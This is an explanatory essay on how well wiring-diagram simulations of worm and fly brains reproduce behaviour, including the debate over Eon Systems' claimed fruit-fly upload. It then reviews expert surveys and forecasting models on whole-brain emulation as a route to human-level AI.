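*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so it looks like the easiest animal to simulate from a wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations combining a model nervous system with a model body and environment now reproduce some basic worm behaviours. This is limited support for the connectome as a basis for simulation, because the modellers had to choose many unknown values. One peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* (2026), a preprint about the pitfalls of such models, called earlier work on the worm "largely unsatisfying". The reviewer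 also asked for a clear statement that the worm connectome used in the preprint is unsigned, meaning that it does not mark which connections excite and which inhibit.

A more direct test is to stimulate neurons in living worms and film how the activity spreads. Shiu and colleagues cite studies in which the anatomical connections alone were poor predictors of the spread, and take this as evidence that signals outside the synapses matter.

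The wiring does carry information. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes an analysis that treated the worm's nervous system as a simple linear network and identified several known circuits. Other researchers have used the anatomy to constrain a model of the whole worm brain, then fitted the model to recorded activity. But the worm's nervous system is complicated despite its small size. Many of its neurons signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so the integrate-and-fire rule describes them poorly, and the wiring varies considerably between individuals.

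### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues applied the integrate-and-fire rule to all 127,400 proofread neurons in a version of the FlyWire map. Every neuron got the same threshold, leak and delay, all taken from earlier work. They tuned only one value, the 0.275 mV per synapse, so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, when the fly is about to feed.

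The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and noted whether MN9 fired at all. They also bred flies in which light could switch on that same type (optogenetics). For each type, they shone the light on ten flies and watched for the rostrum to lift.

| Model's prediction | Types that lifted the rostrum | Types that did not |
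|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95.3%, which is probably the source of a widely quoted figure. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, publicity for a later commercial demonstration reposted by Human Progress, says the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The model's own paper claims only "greater than 90% accuracy" for this test. If the 95% does come from this screen, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether switching on one type of neuron makes a restrained fly lift one part of its proboscis. It doesn't cover the timing or strength of that movement, or any other behavior.

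Of these 106 neuron types, 92 never lift the rostrum, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. A more informative result is that Shiu's model found 10 of the 14 types that do lift it and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type. Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if the screen is excluded.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence than the overall score. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though too weakly to stop it when the sugar was strong, and experiments on living flies confirmed both results. In a circuit for grooming the antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely excite a cell, even though they connect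 to it directly through 78 synapses. Imaging confirmed this, though someone reading the map would probably have expected strong excitation. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons receiving signals from the same group cancel the effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

The team also ran a control with the connection weights shuffled at random. Sugar input at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. The gap is large, though the comparison somewhat favours the real wiring because the team had chosen the model's one free value to produce this response.

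The results depended little on the exact strength of the synapses. When Shiu and colleagues made all synapses 30% stronger or weaker, or changed the relative strength of inhibition by half, 85 to 89% of the model's predictions were still correct. Treating glutamate as excitatory rather than inhibitory did more damage. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

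Some of the model's failures suggest that it lacks relevant biology. All its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model can't reproduce the finding that activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. The model also fails on a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on chemical signals that the model omits. When the team knocked down a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is switched off.

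### Training a model to see motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) fitted most of the missing values, without using any recordings of neural activity, instead of assuming them.

Their model covers 64 types of cell in the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The circuitry repeats regularly across the eye, so the team copied one reconstructed pattern into a grid of 721 columns, giving 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of a type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and that the strength of a single synapse depends only on the two cell types it connects. This left 734 unknown values to fit, compared with more than a million without the connectome. The team then used backpropagation to train 50 versions of the network to estimate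 how things move in video clips.

They compared the models' activity with results from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the motion task was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark ones.

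Further comparisons tested the wiring and the training separately. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted the light preferences well and the motion preferences badly. Trained models that had only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. As in Shiu's model, the signs of the connections were important. Models that had the sign of each connection could still predict the light preferences without exact synapse counts.

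Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works because brains are sparsely wired, with each neuron connecting to only a small share of the others. To test this, they built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. If the wiring data also included rough connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. So connectomics could gain a lot from learning to measure synaptic strength, especially in densely connected circuits.

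The method works only if researchers know what a circuit does. They had studied the fly's motion detectors for decades, so they could choose a sensible task. Choosing a task for a region involved in hunger or memory is much harder, and a model trained on the wrong one could give confident but false predictions.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly next to an animation of brain activity. The fly walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, is the first author of the 2024 fly model and co-wrote the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

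Eon Systems described the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), two days after its announcement of 8 March. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The software converts their activity into simple commands for NeuroMechFly, a published model of the fly's body with 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

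| Behaviour | From the connectome model | From the body software |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Activity in a few descending neurons sets speed and direction | Gait and leg coordination |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons, which recruit grooming neurons | Leg movements |
| Feeding | Taste neurons activate MN9 | Conversion of the signal into movement |

The walking controllers had learned to imitate real flies before Eon connected them to the brain model. Eon also fed the brain model activity from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but called this input "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. Staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The system omits the fly's nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated movement, and reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon acknowledged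 these limits and said its results did not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

Eon did not release enough for a full test. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but did not publish the new part, the connection to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild that connection from Eon's description. The hobbyist's virtual fly shuffled forward only when the software directly stimulated a neuron that commands walking; tasting sugar wasn't enough. This is weak evidence about Eon's own system, but it shows why outsiders would want the missing code.

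Realistic movement is poor evidence that a virtual animal has a realistic brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written soon after the video, argues that the demonstration can't show whether the brain model is doing anything useful, because the body can already walk and groom. A short script that told it to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce a similar video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome. Eon did not use the virtual fly body developed at the Janelia research campus and published by Vaxenburg and colleagues in 2025, but notes that it walks and flies realistically with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for successful actions.

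Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made the same point with an absurd example in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network between the two. The fly's body was soon walking. Srinivas Turaga, a Janelia researcher who worked on the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network linked to the body in this way might make it walk.

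The experiment is a good warning, but it isn't identical to Eon's. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join its components, while Eon's own account describes existing controllers trained by imitation and links partly set by hand. Reviewers also pointed out an obvious gap in the sphinx experiment. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's brain, but did not test this. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a real rhythm that the trained network turned into steps. Navigation by sight would be a harder test.

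Some of the criticism came from people close to Eon. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised the company privately, is quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* as saying he had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in degrees. But the 2024 models would then also count as partial uploads, as would almost any simulation that uses real wiring, so "embodied model" is the more accurate term.

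### Different settings, same recordings

Even a model that matches recordings perfectly can have the wrong internal values. In the integrate-and-fire model, for example, doubling every synaptic weight while also doubling the gap between rest and threshold from 7 to 14 mV does not change the timing of any spike, so spike recordings cannot distinguish the two versions. This ambiguity is harmless, because both versions will also produce the same spikes in the future.

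Other ambiguities do matter. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their 50 models gave different predictions for T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. The cell responded to upward motion in one group of models, responded to downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in a third. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group with the reversed preference was less than half a percent worse at the task than the correct group, so it would be risky to use task error to choose between them if biologists did not already know the answer.

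Shiu and colleagues note that studies of the worm and of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit that controls the stomach, have found that a circuit's wiring limits how it can work but does not determine it.

How much this matters depends on the prediction. To study walking, Brunton and her colleagues simulated the wiring between the fly's brain and its legs many times, giving the neurons different but biologically plausible properties. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that a large majority of the simulations gave similar results. When the team activated the simulated descending neurons one by one, most produced no rhythm, and DNg100 produced the strongest. Stimulating DNg100 in living flies makes them walk forward. The missing values seem to have mattered little here. The study also gives better evidence about wiring than Eon's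 video does, because the rhythm arose in the simulated circuit and not in a controller that could already produce walking.

Even perfect data might not be enough for neuroscientists to understand a brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its complete wiring, could record every transistor and, unlike anyone studying a brain, knew how the chip worked. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some losses stopped one game but not the others. A neuroscientist might have called these "Donkey Kong transistors", although they performed generic operations that the game happened to need. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness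 of the screen, but this didn't reveal their purpose. The methods found patterns but did not show how the chip processes information.

This is a bigger problem for neuromorphic AI than for emulation. Neuromorphic AI depends on extracting the brain's principles, and the usual methods failed to extract those of a far simpler machine. Emulation depends on combining a wiring map with rules for how the components behave, which was enough to make the simulated chip run the games. But engineers designed transistors to be uniform and know how they behave, whereas a fly's neurons come in thousands of types, most of which nobody has measured in detail.

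### Testing which details matter

Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers can reduce these ambiguities by interfering with brains as well as watching them. If two neurons are often active together, one may drive the other, or an unrecorded third neuron may drive both. An experimenter can switch on one neuron at random moments and see whether the other responds. Repeating this across a brain would give an "effectome", a map of how strongly neurons influence one another.

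Testing every pair of neurons in a fly would be impractical, but the connectome shows which pairs to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* presents a method that gives reliable estimates even when unrecorded neurons influence the results. Its analysis of the wiring suggests that the fly brain's activity splits into small, largely independent circuits, which researchers could study one at a time. This finding comes from a model, so experiments on living flies still have to confirm it.

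The microprocessor study is a reason for caution here, since disabling transistors was also a form of interference. But that study tested whether the results would explain the chip. A modeller can use the same kind of experiment more modestly, to reject settings that give the wrong response. In the visual model, one measurement would help constrain several cell types. Selecting the versions in which T4c responds to upward motion also selects those in which two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, have the correct light preferences.

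Researchers could learn which biological details a model needs by studying animals small enough to measure thoroughly. They could build a detailed model of one such animal, simplify it step by step, and see when its predictions begin to fail. If removing neuropeptides makes the predictions fail but replacing branched neurons with point neurons does not, the next project should spend its money on neuropeptides. Suitable data are starting to appear. In September 2026, Google Research described Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary public dataset that combines whole-brain activity and structure from a single larval zebrafish.

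The field also lacks agreed standards for judging the resulting models. Zanichelli and colleagues have made a start by proposing five conditions for a minimal brain emulation. Shiu's fly model arguably fails one of them, because its neurons all have the same electrical properties, except that some are excitatory and others inhibitory. The first standard benchmarks for accuracy measure only how well a model predicts future activity from past recordings and wiring. They don't test how it behaves in a body or responds to interference, so a simulation that gets the causes wrong could still score well.

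One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers could have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be meaningless. Part of the answer is to compare a model with a rewired version of itself. Eon could put a shuffled connectome into its virtual fly, tune it as carefully as the real one and compare the behaviour. It could also silence neurons in the model and in living flies, including neurons it had not used to set up the system, and check whether the behaviour of both changes in the same way. Eon says it is drafting a framework for rating the fidelity of emulations. Outside researchers would need the full code to apply any such test.

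Success in small animals might not carry over to larger ones. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives much of their function, while learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A model of a mouse or a person would therefore depend more on synapse strengths that the individual's experience has changed. Researchers can't copy these strengths from another animal, so they would need a reliable way to read them from the scan.

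## How did experts rank brain emulation up to 2016?

Before 2016, a minority of the experts who answered polls picked brain emulation as a route to human-level AI, and most of its support in the largest poll came from people who attended AGI conferences. The evidence is thin and not very independent, since much of it comes from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. He and Sandberg ran one poll, he co-wrote another, and Sandberg built a forecasting model. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued that emulation could come first, was a research associate there.

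### Polls before 2012

In 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, which marked 50 years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The audience included all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, other prominent researchers and graduate students. They used wireless voting devices to answer multiple-choice questions, but the organisers never published the results. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the results and printed three of the questions in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

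Two of these questions were about when scientists would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. One covered the brain's architecture (how its control is organised) and the other its basic operations (mental steps). The remaining question was when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

| Earliest date | Brain's architecture understood | Brain's basic operations understood | Machines simulate all of human intelligence |
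|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 11% | 18% | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 22% | 21% | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 40% | 29% | 41% |
| Never | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Votes | 110 | 89 | 123 |

The 18% in the top row includes five people who thought scientists already understood enough.

Nearly half of the voters expected scientists to understand the brain's architecture by 2056, but fewer than a fifth expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence by then. These answers can both be right, since scientists could understand the brain before anyone can build such a machine, and "human thought" may have seemed an easier target than "every aspect" of intelligence. The poll is only indirect evidence about emulation, which is supposed to work without that kind of understanding, so someone could vote "never" on the architecture question and still expect emulation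 to succeed.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority thought that "integrative designs", which combine several methods, were more likely to be critical than any narrow technique.

A poll from January 2011 comes closer to measuring which route experts expected to arrive first. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at their institute's conference on machine intelligence how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which meant emulation on the form, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology" and 12 chose "completely artificial". The result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. With so few answers, even a random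 sample would only place support for emulation between about 11% and 43%, and this sample was self-selected.

The same people named milestones that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation or uploading, usually of an animal such as a monkey or a dog. So emulation was familiar to this audience, as it was to attendees of a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of those attendees thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI, but this doesn't show that they expected it to come first.

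### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger and more varied group. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They emailed a short questionnaire to four groups and received 170 replies to 549 invitations.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
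| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |

The philosophy group did little technical work and was often sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group was mostly technical and committed to building general intelligence. The most-cited authors were more senior, and many were American.

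The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 47.9% of respondents. Integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience each got 42.0%, and artificial neural networks got 39.6%. Whole-brain emulation got 29.0%, level with evolutionary algorithms and slightly behind methods "currently completely unknown", which got 32.5%.

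Emulation was the only option on which the groups differed significantly. In the AGI group, 46% ticked it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group's figure was nearly as high as the share of all respondents who ticked cognitive science.

### How far to trust the numbers

Some people in the field may have favoured emulation even though none of the 29 respondents selected it. If a share p of the most-cited authors would have ticked emulation, the chance that 29 of them picked at random would all leave it blank is (1 − p)²⁹. For p = 10% that is about 4.7%, so the result is barely compatible with true support as high as 10%. If support had matched the survey average of 29%, a zero would have turned up about once in 20,000 samples. Support among the most-cited authors was therefore almost certainly below average, unless the 71 who didn't reply held very different views.

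The 29.0% average depends heavily on the answers from the AGI conferences. The published percentages fit a total of 169 answers, which makes 29.0% equal to 49 votes. About 33 of those votes (46% of 72 answers) came from the AGI conferences. Without that group, emulation would have had roughly 16 votes out of 97, or 16%. The survey doesn't show whether people at AGI conferences knew more about emulation than other researchers or were simply more enthusiastic about ambitious ideas. These respondents also knew who was asking, since the researchers who ran the survey had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other.

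The form of the question makes the ranking hard to interpret. The percentages add up to between four and five ticks per respondent on average, so a tick for emulation doesn't mean that someone expected it to come first or even to work by itself. The options also overlap. An emulation would need faster hardware, which was a separate option with 37.3%, and would draw on computational neuroscience. Müller and Bostrom call the list an "eclectic mix" and say the particular options "are not of much significance". They included the question mainly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates, and to check whether those who favoured certain approaches gave different dates. They found no relevant correlation.

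Some answers are inconsistent. About 30 people, or 17.8%, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven gave "never" as the year HLMI would reach a 50% probability. Perhaps some misread the option. A few people also belonged to more than one group, and their answers were counted once for each group, so the 170 replies came from fewer than 170 people.

Another problem is that few of the 170 respondents would have known much about scanning brains or modelling neurons, though they were reasonably well placed to judge neural networks. Of the 170, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and only three gave biology, physiology or neuroscience.

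Müller and Bostrom also worried that sceptics had stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, refused to answer a questionnaire that he considered biased. They wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which did not suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did. Three answers are too few to settle the matter, and the check did not cover opinions about approaches to HLMI.

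The survey is good evidence that emulation had little support among leading AI researchers and much more among people who worked on AGI, but it is poor evidence about which approach would succeed. Its authors said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than produce well-founded predictions.

### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered several routes to machines that greatly exceed human abilities. He treated AI as the most plausible route, but in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that several paths should eventually succeed and that nobody knew which would be first.

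Bostrom took emulation seriously because he thought it would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the second chapter of his book, he thought incremental work could deliver the scanning, translation and hardware by very roughly the middle of the century.

AI written from scratch has no comparable list of requirements. Evolution produced human intelligence, which shows that intelligence is possible but gives little indication of how hard it is to design. Bostrom considered rerunning evolution on a computer and concluded that this would probably take more computing power than will be available for at least a century, unless programmers found a much more efficient version. But a modest AI able to improve its own design might become superhuman quickly and with little warning. The steps to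 emulation are therefore clearer than the steps to AI, which makes emulation easier to forecast but doesn't mean it will arrive sooner.

Bostrom also thought that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a "distorted human-ish mind". He expected early attempts at emulation to yield such a mind before anyone could copy a particular person faithfully.

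Readers of the book disagreed about how likely this is. One participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion compared emulation to stealing a technology that an advanced civilisation has locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools gain the thief nothing until the lock opens, when the thief gets everything at once. Another replied that copying a brain and learning from it lie on a continuum, so partial progress could be useful much earlier.

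Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment supports the lock-picking comparison, although neuromorphic AI would need only a few useful principles, not a full explanation. Attempts to model worms and flies also cast some doubt on Bostrom's claim that emulation needs no theoretical breakthrough.

Bostrom expected that if emulation came first, a second transition would follow, from emulations to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the same guide, notes that a group with a lead in emulation might use it to develop AI with little outside interference.

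### Hanson's case for emulation first

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which emulated people, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson expected this world to arrive "sometime in the next century or so", before other kinds of AI were halfway to human-level abilities. Most of the book assumes cheap emulations and works out the economic and social consequences, so its detailed picture of em society is not evidence that ems will come first, a claim Hanson argued for separately.

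His argument compares two rates of progress. He expected computers, scanners and models of brain cells to become good enough for emulation later this century, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson extrapolated the progress of other kinds of AI from researchers' experience. He said he had asked people with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had covered in the past 20 years. They typically told him 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI would cover only 25 to 50% of it in a century, which leaves plenty of time for emulation to arrive first.

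In his blog post *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson linked this estimate to economic growth. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, so three centuries would contain 20 doublings. If AI advances in step with the economy, faster growth would bring human-level AI sooner. Hanson expected an em economy to double in less than a month, so 20 doublings would take under two years. Even in his scenario, then, emulation might be ahead of other AI only briefly in calendar time, although ems running a thousand times faster than people would experience that period as centuries.

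The estimate of AI progress is the weak point. Nobody has a unit for measuring the distance to human-level ability, and Hanson's sample was informal. When asked for dates, the most-cited authors in the 2012–13 survey gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of HLMI, about 37 years away, while the answers from Hanson's contacts implied centuries. These were different people, but the gap is so large that at least one way of asking must be badly misleading. The rapid advance of language models since then is also hard to reconcile with two to four centuries of steady progress.

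Hanson and Bostrom also disagreed about what researchers would learn on the way to an emulation. Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, people would still understand brains too poorly to usefully reorganise them, apart from a limited set of tweaks. In that case emulation research would do little to speed up other AI, but if Bostrom was right about neuromorphic AI, it could help another kind of AI arrive before emulation.

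### Sandberg's forecast

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate when brain emulation would arrive. A Monte Carlo model calculates a result many times, each time with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, to produce a range of outcomes. Sandberg assumed that a human emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can afford it, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model.

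| Input | Sandberg's assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around the detailed electrophysiology level of the 2008 roadmap, with a spread of about one level |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to past data, so that growth eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the next 30 years |
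| Time to develop scanning | Centred on 10 years, standard deviation 10 |
| Time to learn to interpret scans | A wider range, standard deviation 30 years |

The level of detail determines the computing power C that an emulation needs, using estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. If B is the budget and M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready when

M(t) × B = C

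The emulation arrives when the last requirement is ready:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose one run draws level 5, which the roadmap puts at 10²² operations a second, and a budget of $100 million. The project must wait until a dollar buys 10¹⁴ operations a second. If scanning works by 2041, scientists can interpret the scans by 2052, and hardware reaches that price in 2058, then the run's emulation date is 2058 and hardware is the bottleneck.

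Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with half of the dates between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40%, even assuming that emulation is possible in principle.

The date is also sensitive to the computing trend. Sandberg tried an older dataset and, separately, a plain exponential curve with no ceiling.

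| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs where hardware is never enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 dataset | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, 2001 dataset | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, since the curve has no ceiling |

The exponential gives the latest dates because it follows the slower long-term trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Sandberg wrote that such alternatives "do not change the conclusions drastically", but a shift of half a century makes a large difference to whether emulation could precede other AI.

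In the main version, hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects how much warning people would get, as Bostrom also pointed out. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals while waiting for bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, a field that seems stuck could succeed suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run a great many copies. Energy could also be a constraint, since some runs needed more electricity than the world then produced.

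Sandberg said readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses. He thought the time needed to interpret scans was the hardest to estimate, because researchers would have to know which past projects the work resembles, and they might not find out until they had done most of it.

The way Sandberg's model handles scanning may be a bigger flaw. He treated scanning as an engineering project comparable to the Human Genome Project and put no limit on its cost. At recent zebrafish prices, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, thousands of times the largest computing budget in his model. Including this cost would probably make scanning the bottleneck far more often than 8% of the time, and push the median date back unless prices fell very quickly.

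Even the published dates suggest that other routes to AI would succeed before emulation. The median respondent to the 2012–13 survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2040, when emulations had barely begun to appear in Sandberg's model. Because the survey collected impressions and the model was built on guesses, comparing them gives only a rough idea of what this community believed at the time.

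Other forecasters were more optimistic or more cautious about the method. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists by 2063. They thought the two greatest uncertainties were tiny probes for recording inside living brains and whether the surrounding culture would be cooperative or competitive. Sandberg's model has no separate input for such probes. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts covered only a fraction of the technologies emulation would need, and that slow progress on one of the others could delay the whole project.

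## What place does it have in AI forecasts since 2016?

Since 2016, the largest surveys and assessments of AI have mostly left out brain emulation, or mentioned the brain only as a comparison or a source of ideas. The main exception, from the research organisation RAND, is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which still includes emulation as an alternative route to AGI, in two paragraphs of an appendix. Forecasters have used the brain far more often to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need.

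### Surveys that ask when

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 round, which drew responses from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team asked about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the chance of very rapid progress afterwards, the effects on society, the inputs that drive AI research, 32 narrower milestones, reasons for disagreement, and safety. They did not ask which approach was most likely to succeed. They had consulted all earlier surveys of AI experts and based their definition of HLMI on the 2012–13 survey, in which emulation was one of 17 options, but they developed their own questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers.

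AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that almost all the questions stayed the same in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which makes the answers easy to compare, but nobody restored the question about approaches. The nearest substitute is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. Neuroscience was not an option, although an idea taken from the brain might count as a better algorithm.

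AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by the dates below.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
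| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These dates are rough. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, yet respondents in the latest round put the two events 56 years apart. In 2023, people asked to name the year with a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Other surveys also focused on dates. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, wanted to update the 2012–13 survey because of advances such as deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers. He also objected that few of the earlier survey's respondents were leading experts and that the largest group worked on AGI. The median date was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)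 gave a date of 2060 for machines that can do almost all economically relevant work. It also included people from the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Any of these dates could include forecasts of emulation. AI Impacts defines HLMI as "unaided machines" that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and an emulated person running on a computer could fit that definition. A respondent who expected emulation to arrive first could therefore have given the date they expected it, and the survey would not have recorded the reason.

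The requirement to be cheaper puts emulation at a disadvantage, though. Under the 2012–13 definition, a machine only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person. In his 2014 forecasting model, Sandberg allowed computing budgets of up to $1 billion for an emulation, but estimated that one would start to compete with human workers at around $1 million. A billion-dollar emulation could therefore have met the earlier definition but not the later one. If the price of computing halved every two years, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take about 20 years.

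### What other assessments say about the brain

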